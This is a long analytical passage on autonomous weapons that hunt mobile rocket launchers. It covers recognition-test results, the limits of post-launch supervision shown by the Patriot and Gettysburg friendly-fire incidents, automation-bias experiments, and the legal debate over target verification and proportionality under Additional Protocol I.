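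Raising the confidence threshold helps only if the software is less confident about look-alikes than about real targets. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it is. In a test on bird photographs, a classifier wrongly accepted 16.3% of images of species it had not learned as a known species. The rate rose to 44.2% among the images of unfamiliar species to which it had assigned a confidence of at least 0.9. The test did not involve weapons, but a truck that closely resembles a launcher presents the same kind of problem. The tenfold fall in false matches in the worked example might not occur for the trucks that look most like launchers.

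Wood also proposes giving the weapon a list of markings it must not strike. Article 36 is wary of this because many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible. The law presumes that an object is civilian unless there is evidence that it is military, whereas a no-strike list in effect requires civilians to make themselves recognisable to a sensor. Commanders might also feel freer to send the weapon into places they know little about. Article 36 therefore suggests that operators should not count on the list when they estimate harm to civilians. The list could then prevent some wrong strikes without becoming a reason to accept a riskier mission.

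### What tests of target recognition have found

Recent tests support the concern about unfamiliar surroundings. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested software that identifies vehicles in radar images. The images came from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a large collection showing 40 types of civilian vehicle from several angles and in several kinds of scene.

Shaya first trained and tested a network on images from the same scenes, and it named the right vehicle type 90.8% of the time. When Shaya trained and tested the network on images with the vehicle blanked out, it still scored 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. The network could evidently learn a lot from the ground around a vehicle.

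In a second test, Shaya trained the network on two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then tested it on vehicles at a factory, in a city and in woodland. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. Removing the background from both the training and the test images raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background accounted for only a small part of the fall. A model previously trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, scoring 16.8% on the new scenes.

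Accuracy also depended on the angle from which the radar looked down. In tests that kept the amount of training data constant, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. A commander could restrict the weapon to approach angles for which it has good reference images, if the terrain and enemy air defences allow.

Gaps in the reference library caused a more dangerous kind of error. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and of ten others only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network identified those ten correctly just 9% of the time and labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 types. If a weapon's library included launchers at a steep angle but lacked a common local truck, its software might label the truck a launcher instead of treating it as unknown. Shaya proposes that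 such systems refer an image to an analyst when the gap in angle is large. A weapon with no link to an analyst would then have to hold its fire.

These accuracy figures show that a network's high score in familiar scenes is poor evidence of how it will perform elsewhere. They do not measure how often a weapon would mistake a civilian vehicle for a target. The network had to choose among 40 civilian types, so confusing one car with another counted as an error, even though neither would be a target for a weapon assigned to strike launchers.

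Camouflage produced a smaller but still large drop in a test with ordinary photographs. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on seven of those types with and without camouflage. Camouflage lowered the detector's score from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100, on a measure that reflects both whether it names the vehicle correctly and how accurately it locates it. The score was 54.1 with foliage, 60.4 with netting and 75.4 with a special camouflage that mainly changes the surface texture.

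Adding artificial camouflage to some of the training images raised the overall score to 69.9, which recovered less than half the loss. Most of the test photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, in which a person could see the vehicle clearly. A weapon looking down from a distance would usually have less visual detail. The camouflaged test set had only 303 images, all of military vehicles, so the results are better evidence about missed and misnamed targets than about strikes on civilian trucks.

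Off-the-shelf software did much worse in a test by defence companies and research institutes. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. The footage was new and private, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. The best detector scored 29.3% on a standard measure of detection. No detector reached 10% on a stricter version of that measure for small objects seen from the air.

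The score was low partly because of a technicality: some detectors found a tank but left its gun barrel outside the box they drew. The detectors also had no training on military images, which Liezenga and colleagues conclude remains crucial. A military system with a large private image library could well do better. But the test was also easier than a weapon's task in one important way, because it put tanks, vans and cars into a single "vehicle" class, so a detector could get full marks without telling a tank from a car.

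Reifschneider's study of boats comes closer to the figure the worked example needs, because it reports how often a defence system flagged harmless traffic. The study combined recorded movements of real vessels with simulated attacks. A check on how fast a boat was closing on the protected asset flagged 94% to 95% of simulated direct attacks by boats posing as recreational craft at 15 to 20 knots, compared with 12% for a check on speed alone. When either check was enough to flag a boat, the system wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless traffic overall, but 12.3% of recreational boats.

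A commander who relied on the overall figure near a marina would greatly underestimate the number of false alarms. The same could happen with the invented 2% rate for trucks. If that rate were a national average, and trucks in the search area were two and a half times as likely as average to fit the launcher profile, the expected number of wrong strikes among the 200 trucks would be ten instead of four.

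## What can the commander still do after launch?

The limits in an order stay fixed after launch, while the trucks, crews and villagers in the area keep moving. The commander can then correct a mistake only if someone can learn of it and stop the weapon.

Under the rocket-launcher order, for example, the weapon might find an object that fits the launcher profile and send an image of it over a radio link. An operator might then see that the object is a truck carrying drainage pipes and send an abort command, making the weapon turn away. To do this, the operator needs a link that stays connected, an image clear enough to show the mistake, time to judge it, and an abort command that still works at that stage of the attack.

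The operator can have very little time to call off a strike. Suppose the weapon strikes 20 seconds after it matches an object to a stated target type. If the image and the command each take two seconds to arrive, and the weapon can't turn away in the last four seconds, the operator has 12 seconds to decide.

### How jamming, speed and numbers defeat supervision

An enemy who jams the link prevents the commander from monitoring the weapon or aborting its strikes. Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon will do if this happens. If it holds its fire, the enemy can protect launchers with a jammer. If it continues, nobody supervises the remaining strikes.

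The U.S. military once developed a weapon much like the one in the example. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the American think tank CNAS, describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy anything that matched its target library. It did well in tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions. A data link could have let operators intervene, but it would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities.

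The faster an engagement is, the less time the commander has to judge. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on American air defence, and considers engagements with ballistic missiles too fast and complex for a human to direct step by step. A weapon that hunts launchers gives the operator more time to decide. It could circle for a minute while the operator studies the image, although the launcher might drive off or its crew might shoot the weapon down.

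Large numbers of weapons use up the operator's attention. In the last section's worked example, one weapon was expected to make 8.5 matches in two hours. Thirty such weapons, each searching its own area, would make about 255 matches, or one every 28 seconds. An operator who needed 30 seconds for each match would fall behind even if the matches came at regular intervals.

Long quiet periods also cause trouble, because people are very poor at staying alert while monitoring a system that almost never requires intervention. An American general quoted by Hawley described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

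### Supervised, recallable or beyond reach

Some communication links might let the commander end the mission but not see what the weapon is about to strike. The table compares a weapon with such a link to one that is fully supervised and one that nobody can contact.

| Event after launch | Supervised weapon | Weapon that can only be recalled | Weapon beyond reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matches a civilian truck | The operator can stop the strike if the image reveals the mistake in time | The strike goes ahead because nobody sees the match | The strike goes ahead |
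| A launcher crew surrenders | The operator can stop the strike if the crew is visible | The commander can end the mission if somebody else reports the surrender in time | The strike goes ahead |
| A patrol reports families camping in the area | The operator can block strikes near them | The commander can end the whole mission | The weapon searches until its time or strikes run out |
| The enemy jams the link | The weapon follows its programmed response | The weapon follows its programmed response | Nothing changes |

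Recall is most useful when new information comes from a source other than the weapon. For example, if a reconnaissance drone shows that the first strike hit a truck and that all the launchers have left, the commander can prevent further wrong strikes by recalling the weapon. But recalling it to protect one camp also means losing the chance to strike any launchers it has not yet found.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

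Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, attackers must call off or pause an attack once it becomes apparent that its target is civilian or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

An operator supervising a weapon has a fairly clear duty to stop a strike on seeing that the supposed launcher is a civilian truck. A later section covers criminal liability for failing to intervene. If the weapon can only be recalled, a commander who learns that its next strikes would probably cause excessive harm must recall it, even if the launchers then escape.

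A commander who can no longer reach the weapon may learn of the families and be unable to stop the attack. The law can hardly require the commander to stop it in that case, but the commander could still warn the families and hold back any weapons not yet launched.

The duty is harder to apply when nobody is watching the attack. The treaty does not specify to whom the mistake must become apparent. Read literally, the duty never arises if nobody learns of the mistake, so a commander could avoid it by choosing a weapon that reports nothing. That would be a strange result for a rule meant to protect civilians. On a more demanding reading, a force must maintain whatever means of learning about mistakes and stopping attacks are practical in the circumstances. The same article supports this reading, because it also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations.

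Even the demanding reading probably doesn't forbid every weapon that nobody can recall. Artillery crews can't recall a shell, and the treaty doesn't ban artillery. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while the weapon in the example searches for two hours, during which far more can change. Programmed conditions can partly replace recall, as when a Harpy breaks off because a radar has stopped transmitting, but they cover only changes that designers foresaw and sensors can measure. Commanders who can't supervise a weapon after launch therefore have to rely more on the checks before it.

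### The Tornado shootdown

Two accidents with the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how supervision can fail even when the crew is at the controls. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, the Patriot's job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but the Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. A friendly aircraft was therefore outside both permitted target types.

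Hawley explains that the Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, an operator can abort the missile in flight.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot air-defence crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Tornado's flight profile met the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began its descent. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. The system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew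 had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The inquiry found several causes:

- The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than those that Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
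- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed radio link to headquarters and a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a cause, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the missile launched itself. The British summary describes the crew launching the missile but does not name the engagement mode.

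If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had not focused on recognising false alarms. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules themselves among the causes of the shootdown.

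### The F/A-18 shootdown

Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to U.S. Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also detected what appeared to be a missile and concluded that it was the target. Each report made the units more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

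This agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because the batteries used the same kind of radar and classification software and could therefore share an error, as two copies of one recognition program would. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses American military operations, reports that an early-warning aircraft, a different kind of source, had tracked both Navy jets and correctly reported them as friendly. The Patriot system did not connect that report with its own track, and the operator did not examine the track information before giving the order.

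The officer who gave the order may not have meant to fire. After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so units kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. According to Hawley, the officer at the command centre ordered the launchers to "ready" only as a preparation. Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers was enough to make it fire. CNA also reports that the system fired automatically a few seconds after the order.

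The accounts differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command found that operators mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley says that interference had created a track where there was no object, and that the Patriot missile found the aircraft with its own seeker. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort after launch, but Central Command took no disciplinary action. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight.

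Another crew seems to have done better that night. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a Dallas television station, cites unnamed sources who said the system also labelled the second F/A-18 a ballistic missile. Officers at a battery about 100 miles to the south had more time, and despite an order to launch, they held their fire while they checked the flight data. If this is right, a human check could work when the crew looked at the object's speed and path as well as its symbol.

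### What the inquiries changed

In both accidents, the system had labeled the object as a permitted target type, and the crew treated that label as evidence about the object. They were supposed to check the system's classification, but the symbol on their screens came from that same classification. An operator who supervises the launcher-hunting weapon by watching "launcher" icons on a map would have the same problem. Live video would give the operator a better chance of catching a mistake.

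The Defense Science Board described the wartime protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. The crews instead faced nine ballistic missiles among about 41,000 coalition flights. The system engaged all nine missiles, probably successfully each time, but with so many friendly flights, even a tiny error rate could cause accidents. Two of the eleven American engagements hit friendly aircraft.

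In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the crews' trust to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but operator training did not cover this, and the units' culture favoured "trusting the system without question".

The inquiries and reviews led to several kinds of recommendation:

- The British board asked for research into IFF failures and closer coordination over the use of airspace. A senior commander added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure.
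- The Defense Science Board called for better IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft, a better shared picture of the airspace and more operator control over engagements.
- Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory asked for a redesign of operators' roles and for more expert crews.

The Air Force meanwhile withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get approval first. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system. But in 2017 Hawley still found the training too short, and similar errors still occurred in tests.

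The Patriot cases are an imperfect guide to the launcher order. The crews believed a missile was about to hit them or the troops they were protecting, whereas an operator hunting launchers from a distance can often let one escape. But the crews had a working connection to their own launchers, and a remote operator may not have one to the weapon.

A more recent accident shows that an abort also depends on communication between people. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two U.S. Navy jets in the Red Sea after its crew misidentified them as anti-ship missiles. The captain made the decision to fire, so the engagement was not automatic. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile narrowly missed. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer responsible for the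 strike group's battle watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that those on duty did not know their identification friend or foe (IFF) system was failing.

### Experiments on over-reliance

People sometimes rely too much on a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject good output, which they call algorithm aversion. Experiments have found both, but the results depend heavily on the participants and the task.

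Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found a very large effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission with 12 rounds. In each round they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer. They could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

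When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their initial identifications were right in 72.1% of rounds, but after the robot disagreed their accuracy was 53.8%, close to chance. Those who changed their answers had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers.

The task was deliberately uncertain, and participants could not look at the marked image again or learn how often the robot was wrong. They resembled an operator with a blurred image and 12 seconds more than one with clear video of a truck, who would have better grounds for disagreeing.

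Military training may help people judge how far to trust an algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people with the least experience of AI tended slightly towards aversion to it, while automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same experiment to 236 cadets at the U.S. military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less bias than the public and better-calibrated trust in the algorithm.

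Kahn and colleagues caution that they can't prove training was the reason. The cadets were also volunteers answering a survey that typically took 12 minutes, which is very different from working a night shift in a command post.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) similarly found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that found a bias had recruited online workers with no stake in the answer. But the Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification even though they were trained professionals whose lives seemed to be at stake. Expertise probably helps only if it includes knowledge of how the machine fails.

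Supervising a weapon could also be harder than these tasks, for two reasons. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators may thus give the least scrutiny to the errors of a weapon that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues also note that people tend to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. Participants in the experiments had to answer, but an operator supervising a weapon can let a wrong strike happen by doing nothing.

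### Can good limits protect better than a late check?

CNA argues that human control works best when much of it comes before firing. People make mistakes when they decide under pressure, and misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that U.S. forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In 2011, for example, soldiers there mistook girls cutting grass for armed men, killing one and wounding four.

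More time and a clearer view of the target do not always help. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew watched a convoy for about three and a half hours before helicopters attacked it, causing 23 civilian casualties. Analysts had noticed children and told the drone crew, but their report never reached the troops who decided to attack.

Overriding the machine can also be a mistake. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

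CNA's positive evidence comes from changes that international forces made in Afghanistan from 2009. The forces studied normal civilian activity beforehand and positioned troops so they would have less need for heavy weapons. Civilian casualties fell over time, without apparent harm to the missions. CNA finds that similar opportunities were missed in the F/A-18 case, such as return corridors that planners could have set up before anyone had to judge a radar track.

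The launcher example shows how strong this argument can be. An operator who stopped half of the four expected wrong strikes would leave two, whereas excluding the main road left only 0.4. Doing both would leave 0.2, if the operator still stopped half.

However, the evidence from Afghanistan supports adding early controls more than removing late ones, because humans there still made the final decisions. Even in Uruzgan, the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that women were present.

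Limits can most safely replace supervision where little can change after launch. CNAS gives the example of CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine that listened for hostile submarines and ignored surface ships. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. The rocket-launcher order, by contrast, applies to an area with roads, villages and moving traffic.

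## Can the legal checks on a target be made before launch?

If a commander cannot check a weapon's targets after launch, either a human must check them beforehand or the weapon must check them itself. Three main rules of the law of armed conflict apply. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause excessive civilian harm in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

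One of these precautions is target verification. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it must do everything feasible to check that the targets are military objectives and that the Protocol does not prohibit the attack. The duty is also part of customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the treaty, such as the United States.

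An object must pass two tests to be a military objective. It must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher passes the first test by its nature, while a hotel used to house troops passes it only while they are staying there.

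### Why verification needs a particular object

Sari argues that nobody can finish verifying targets when activating a weapon that has been given only a target type. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean the particular people or objects that the attacker will strike. Someone who knows that rocket launchers in general are lawful targets still doesn't know whether the vehicle in front of a sensor is a launcher or a lorry, and the duty to verify concerns that vehicle.

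The drafting history and court judgments both support this reading. A 1958 draft already required attackers to make sure that objectives were "duly identified". When the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the general Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the appeal judges refused to treat attacks as lawful just because they took place in a certain kind of zone. Neither case involved a weapon that chose its own targets, so they are good evidence of what an attacker must verify but do not settle whether a machine may do part of the verification.

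Sari then divides verification into four parts:

1. Gather information about the object and its surroundings.
2. Assess how reliable that information is.
3. Classify the object legally.
4. Confirm that the object about to be struck is the one that passed the earlier checks.

In the earlier hangar example, headquarters does the first three parts from a file, and the aircrew do the fourth by matching the building below them to that file.

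Under the rocket-launcher order, the commander has no file on any particular launcher. When the commander activates the weapon, it has not yet found a launcher, so there is nothing to confirm. Sari concludes that the duty cannot be fully met until the weapon has identified an individual target.

He also finds that armies already treat verification as a continuing duty. The Danish and Norwegian military manuals, for example, require attackers to keep reassessing an object after it goes on an approved target list.

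A commander might reply that the Protocol requires only what is feasible, and that nothing more was feasible after launch. Governments chose that standard deliberately. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, the United Kingdom objected that a duty to "ensure" correct identification would be unrealistic.

But the reply fails if the commander had a better option. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. The lawyer William Boothby, whom Sari cites, holds that the attacker should send a crewed mission if it can verify the target and an autonomous one cannot. The commander's reply is therefore strongest when no alternative exists, for instance because enemy air defences would shoot down any crewed aircraft.

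### Who does each part

The table applies Sari's four parts to the hangar and to his two configurations. The first configuration is the Harpy, and the second is a hypothetical system, based on the SPICE-250, that searches for two types of vehicle and ranks what it finds.

| Part of the duty | Air strike on the hangar | Harpy | System with two target types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Intelligence staff compile the file | Humans compile the signature library, and the weapon detects emissions in the area | Humans prepare the target profiles, and the weapon detects vehicles in the area |
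| Assess reliability | Staff check the file's sources and age | Humans set how close a match must be, and the weapon applies that standard | The same, but the weapon relies on learned visual features |
| Classify legally | The validation board decides that this hangar is a lawful target | Humans decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets | Humans decide that air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns are lawful targets |
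| Confirm the object | The aircrew identify the building | The weapon determines that this emitter is a hostile radar | The weapon classifies this vehicle, tracks it and checks the match again before striking |

In both autonomous cases, humans finish the legal classification before launch, and the weapon then confirms the object. The second system performs more of the duty because it relies on visual proxies and has to track the vehicle until the strike. If it also revised its own profiles, it would begin changing the legal classification that humans had approved.

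However, humans can finish the legal classification in advance only if everything in the target type has the same legal status. That is nearly true of rocket launchers, but a burnt-out launcher in a scrapyard may still fit the profile, and so may one that the commander's own troops captured an hour ago. Destroying either would probably offer no military advantage, so neither would be a lawful target.

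### Why proportionality may have to wait

Sari similarly argues that nobody can judge proportionality, which means comparing the expected civilian harm with the military advantage, without knowing what the target is, where it is and who is nearby. The assessment for a radar in an empty field differs from the one for an identical radar beside a clinic. He also argues that the proportionality rule covers only an attack on a specific military objective, so it does not apply until a person or the weapon has chosen one.

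The same problem affects Article 57(3), under which an attacker who can choose between military objectives offering a similar advantage must choose the one likely to put civilians in the least danger. Suppose the weapon has one strike left and finds one launcher in an empty orchard and another behind a school. The commander should choose the launcher in the orchard, but does not know there is a choice to make.

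Sari sees three ways to meet these duties after launch:

- The weapon can send its sensor data to a human, who makes the judgement. This slows the attack and needs a working link.
- The weapon can make the judgement itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI systems are not up to this, because proportionality requires weighing values in context.
- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a possible risk to civilians. This demands less of the technology but rules out many strikes, and civilian objects such as houses are harder to avoid than people.

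The rule against strikes within 500 m of a village is a crude version of the third option.

Sari's claim seems too strong for some settings. The treaty test depends on what harm an attacker "may" expect, which is a forecast, and a forecast can cover many targets at once. If a weapon hunts submarines at a depth where there are no civilians, the expected civilian harm is close to zero whichever submarine it finds, and a commander can judge that before launch. The judgement is harder when the expected harm depends on which target the weapon finds and when. Daniele Amoroso, another lawyer Sari cites, takes a roughly similar view. He considers a proportionality judgement made at the planning stage adequate only for weapons that do not loiter and that carry out deliberate, pre-planned missions.

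### The Red Cross: check every possible strike first

The ICRC, by contrast, concludes that humans must assess whether an attack is lawful before they activate an autonomous weapon, because such a weapon by definition needs no human after activation. It holds that machines may carry out technical tasks, but only humans can determine whether an attack is lawful.

The commander then has to be satisfied that "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, whatever triggers them, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. In judging this, the commander has to account for reasonably foreseeable changes after launch, such as farmers going out to their fields at dawn.

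That is very demanding for the rocket-launcher order. If the commander divides the area into one-kilometre squares and the two hours into ten-minute periods, there are 1,200 combinations of place and time to consider (100 × 12), and each could have different civilians in it. With an area of 2 km by 2 km and a search of 30 minutes, there are only 12 (4 × 3). The ICRC argues for strict limits on area, duration and target type because nobody could realistically make the assessment without them.

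The ICRC also warns that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions alone. In its view, attackers must make a full assessment before launch and keep their information current up to launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

Sari objects that technical tasks cannot be separated from legal ones as neatly as the ICRC claims. A weapon that checks whether a vehicle matches a profile to a set level of confidence is gathering information and assessing how reliable it is, and the legal duty includes both. He adds that if humans must do all of the verification before activation, and the last part cannot be done by then, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that result because, in their view, machines cannot exercise the discretion that the law demands. The ICRC does not accept it, so Sari thinks it should drop the claim that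 legal assessments can never be left to a machine.

The ICRC could reply that if a commander has good reason to believe that everything able to trigger the weapon is a lawful target, then whichever object triggers it has in effect already passed the check. That reasoning could work for the submarine hunter, but not for the launcher order while 200 civilian trucks are in the area and some fit the profile. The ICRC's position therefore permits some autonomous weapons, but mainly in places where little besides lawful targets could trigger them.

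### The United States: judge the risk at activation

The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the Geneva negotiations, addresses weapons that strike targets their commander did not know about at activation. In one of its two examples, a vehicle's defence system shoots down incoming rockets. In the other, a commander who expects a tank attack places anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. The United States considers that both uses can be lawful, even though nobody knows when the weapon is activated which rocket or tank will trigger it.

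On this view, a commander can comply with the rule of distinction by intending to attack only potential military objectives and by using a weapon that identifies them reliably enough. To assess proportionality, the commander weighs the risk to civilians from activating the weapon against the expected advantage. The commander must also take other feasible precautions, such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms.

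The American paper agrees with the ICRC that these legal duties fall on combatants and not on machines. It has the commander assess the risk before or at activation. In a 2025 working paper that Sari quotes, the United States adds that after activation an autonomous weapon can carry out "all actions necessary to engage the target" without an operator. Both therefore place the main human judgement at about the same time, but the ICRC requires the commander to be confident that each possible strike would be lawful, whereas the United States asks whether the overall risk is acceptable.

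The American test is much easier to apply to the launcher order, but the paper does not specify what level of reliability is enough. It does suggest some factors when discussing software that advises a human: how often the software mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether other information supports its assessment and how urgent the decision is. For the launcher weapon, these factors would favour launching when fresh intelligence places launchers in the area and rockets are already falling, and would count against launching on a two-day-old report.

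The United States also argues that the law may sometimes favour an autonomous weapon. If a new weapon could block a mountain pass with less risk to civilians than artillery fire or a minefield, using it might be a required precaution. This is the same comparison of available weapons that Boothby and the ICRC make, and in this case it favours the autonomous weapon.

The CCW GGE (2019), the group of government experts that meets in Geneva, recorded some governments' view that human judgement must be close in time to an attack to be meaningful. By that standard, even a careful decision made two hours before the last strike might come too early.

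### One attack or ten?

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as an "attack". Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether offensive or defensive. It does not specify whether a weapon that makes ten strikes in two hours carries out one attack or ten, or whether the attack begins when the weapon is activated.

| View | What counts as an attack | When it begins |
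|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a target | At activation |
| United States | It depends on the operation, and one firing may be only part of an attack | Activation alone might not be an attack |
| Narrowest reading | Each firing | When the weapon selects or fires at the target |

In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates the launcher weapon begins up to ten attacks at that moment, although the last may end two hours later. This ensures that each attack begins with a human decision. The ICRC compares this with the rules on mines, several of which apply when soldiers lay a mine and not when somebody steps on it. The United States also cites mines, to show that a weapon can be lawful even if nobody knows its target in advance. Neither comparison fits the launcher weapon well, because it can travel across 100 square kilometres, while a mine stays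 where soldiers put it.

In *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), Jonathan Kwik attributes much of the dispute over whether autonomous weapons are lawful to these different ideas of an attack. Sari reports Kwik's finding that the narrowest reading would practically rule such weapons out. If each firing is a separate attack that requires its own human decision, the launcher weapon can never comply, because no human decides on any individual firing.

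The definition of an attack also affects proportionality. Suppose the area contains five launchers, four in open fields and one beside a farmhouse where six people live. If the five strikes form one attack, the commander weighs six expected deaths against the destruction of five launchers. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander weighs those six deaths against the destruction of only the launcher beside the farmhouse. The law sets no fixed ratio of deaths to launchers destroyed, but a commander could reasonably find six deaths acceptable for destroying five launchers and excessive for destroying one.

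Several states, including the United Kingdom and Germany, assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC allows a commander to consider the wider operation only when the strikes are connected, as when several weapons attack radars to break up a single air-defence system. The five launchers might qualify if they belonged to one battery that was shelling a town. If they belonged to unrelated units and were only in the same search area by chance, the ICRC would have the commander justify each strike separately. Otherwise, a commander could make a strike easier to justify by drawing a larger search area.

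How long the duty to cancel an attack applies also depends on when the attack begins. If it begins at activation, the duty clearly applies for the whole two hours, but if it begins only when the weapon selects a target, there may be just a few seconds left to cancel it.

### Can a machine make a legal check?

Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that requires humans to do the verification themselves. The duty falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack, but the text does not restrict the tools they may use. Boothby calls the provision "agnostic" about whether a human or something else carries out the precautions. He concludes that the weapon itself must make the determinations if no human was able to ensure compliance in advance. But in 2016 he thought weapons that decide on attacks were unlikely to comply with the targeting rules for the foreseeable future, except in unusual places without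 civilians.

Moyes, who wrote *Target Profiles*, took the opposite view in 2016. He argued that the law addresses humans, and that programming a machine to identify and attack military objectives on its own is "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law". Damian Copeland makes a narrower argument from the treaty's wording. Under the treaty, attackers who are in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not a military objective. Copeland thinks words like "doubt" refer to something only humans experience.

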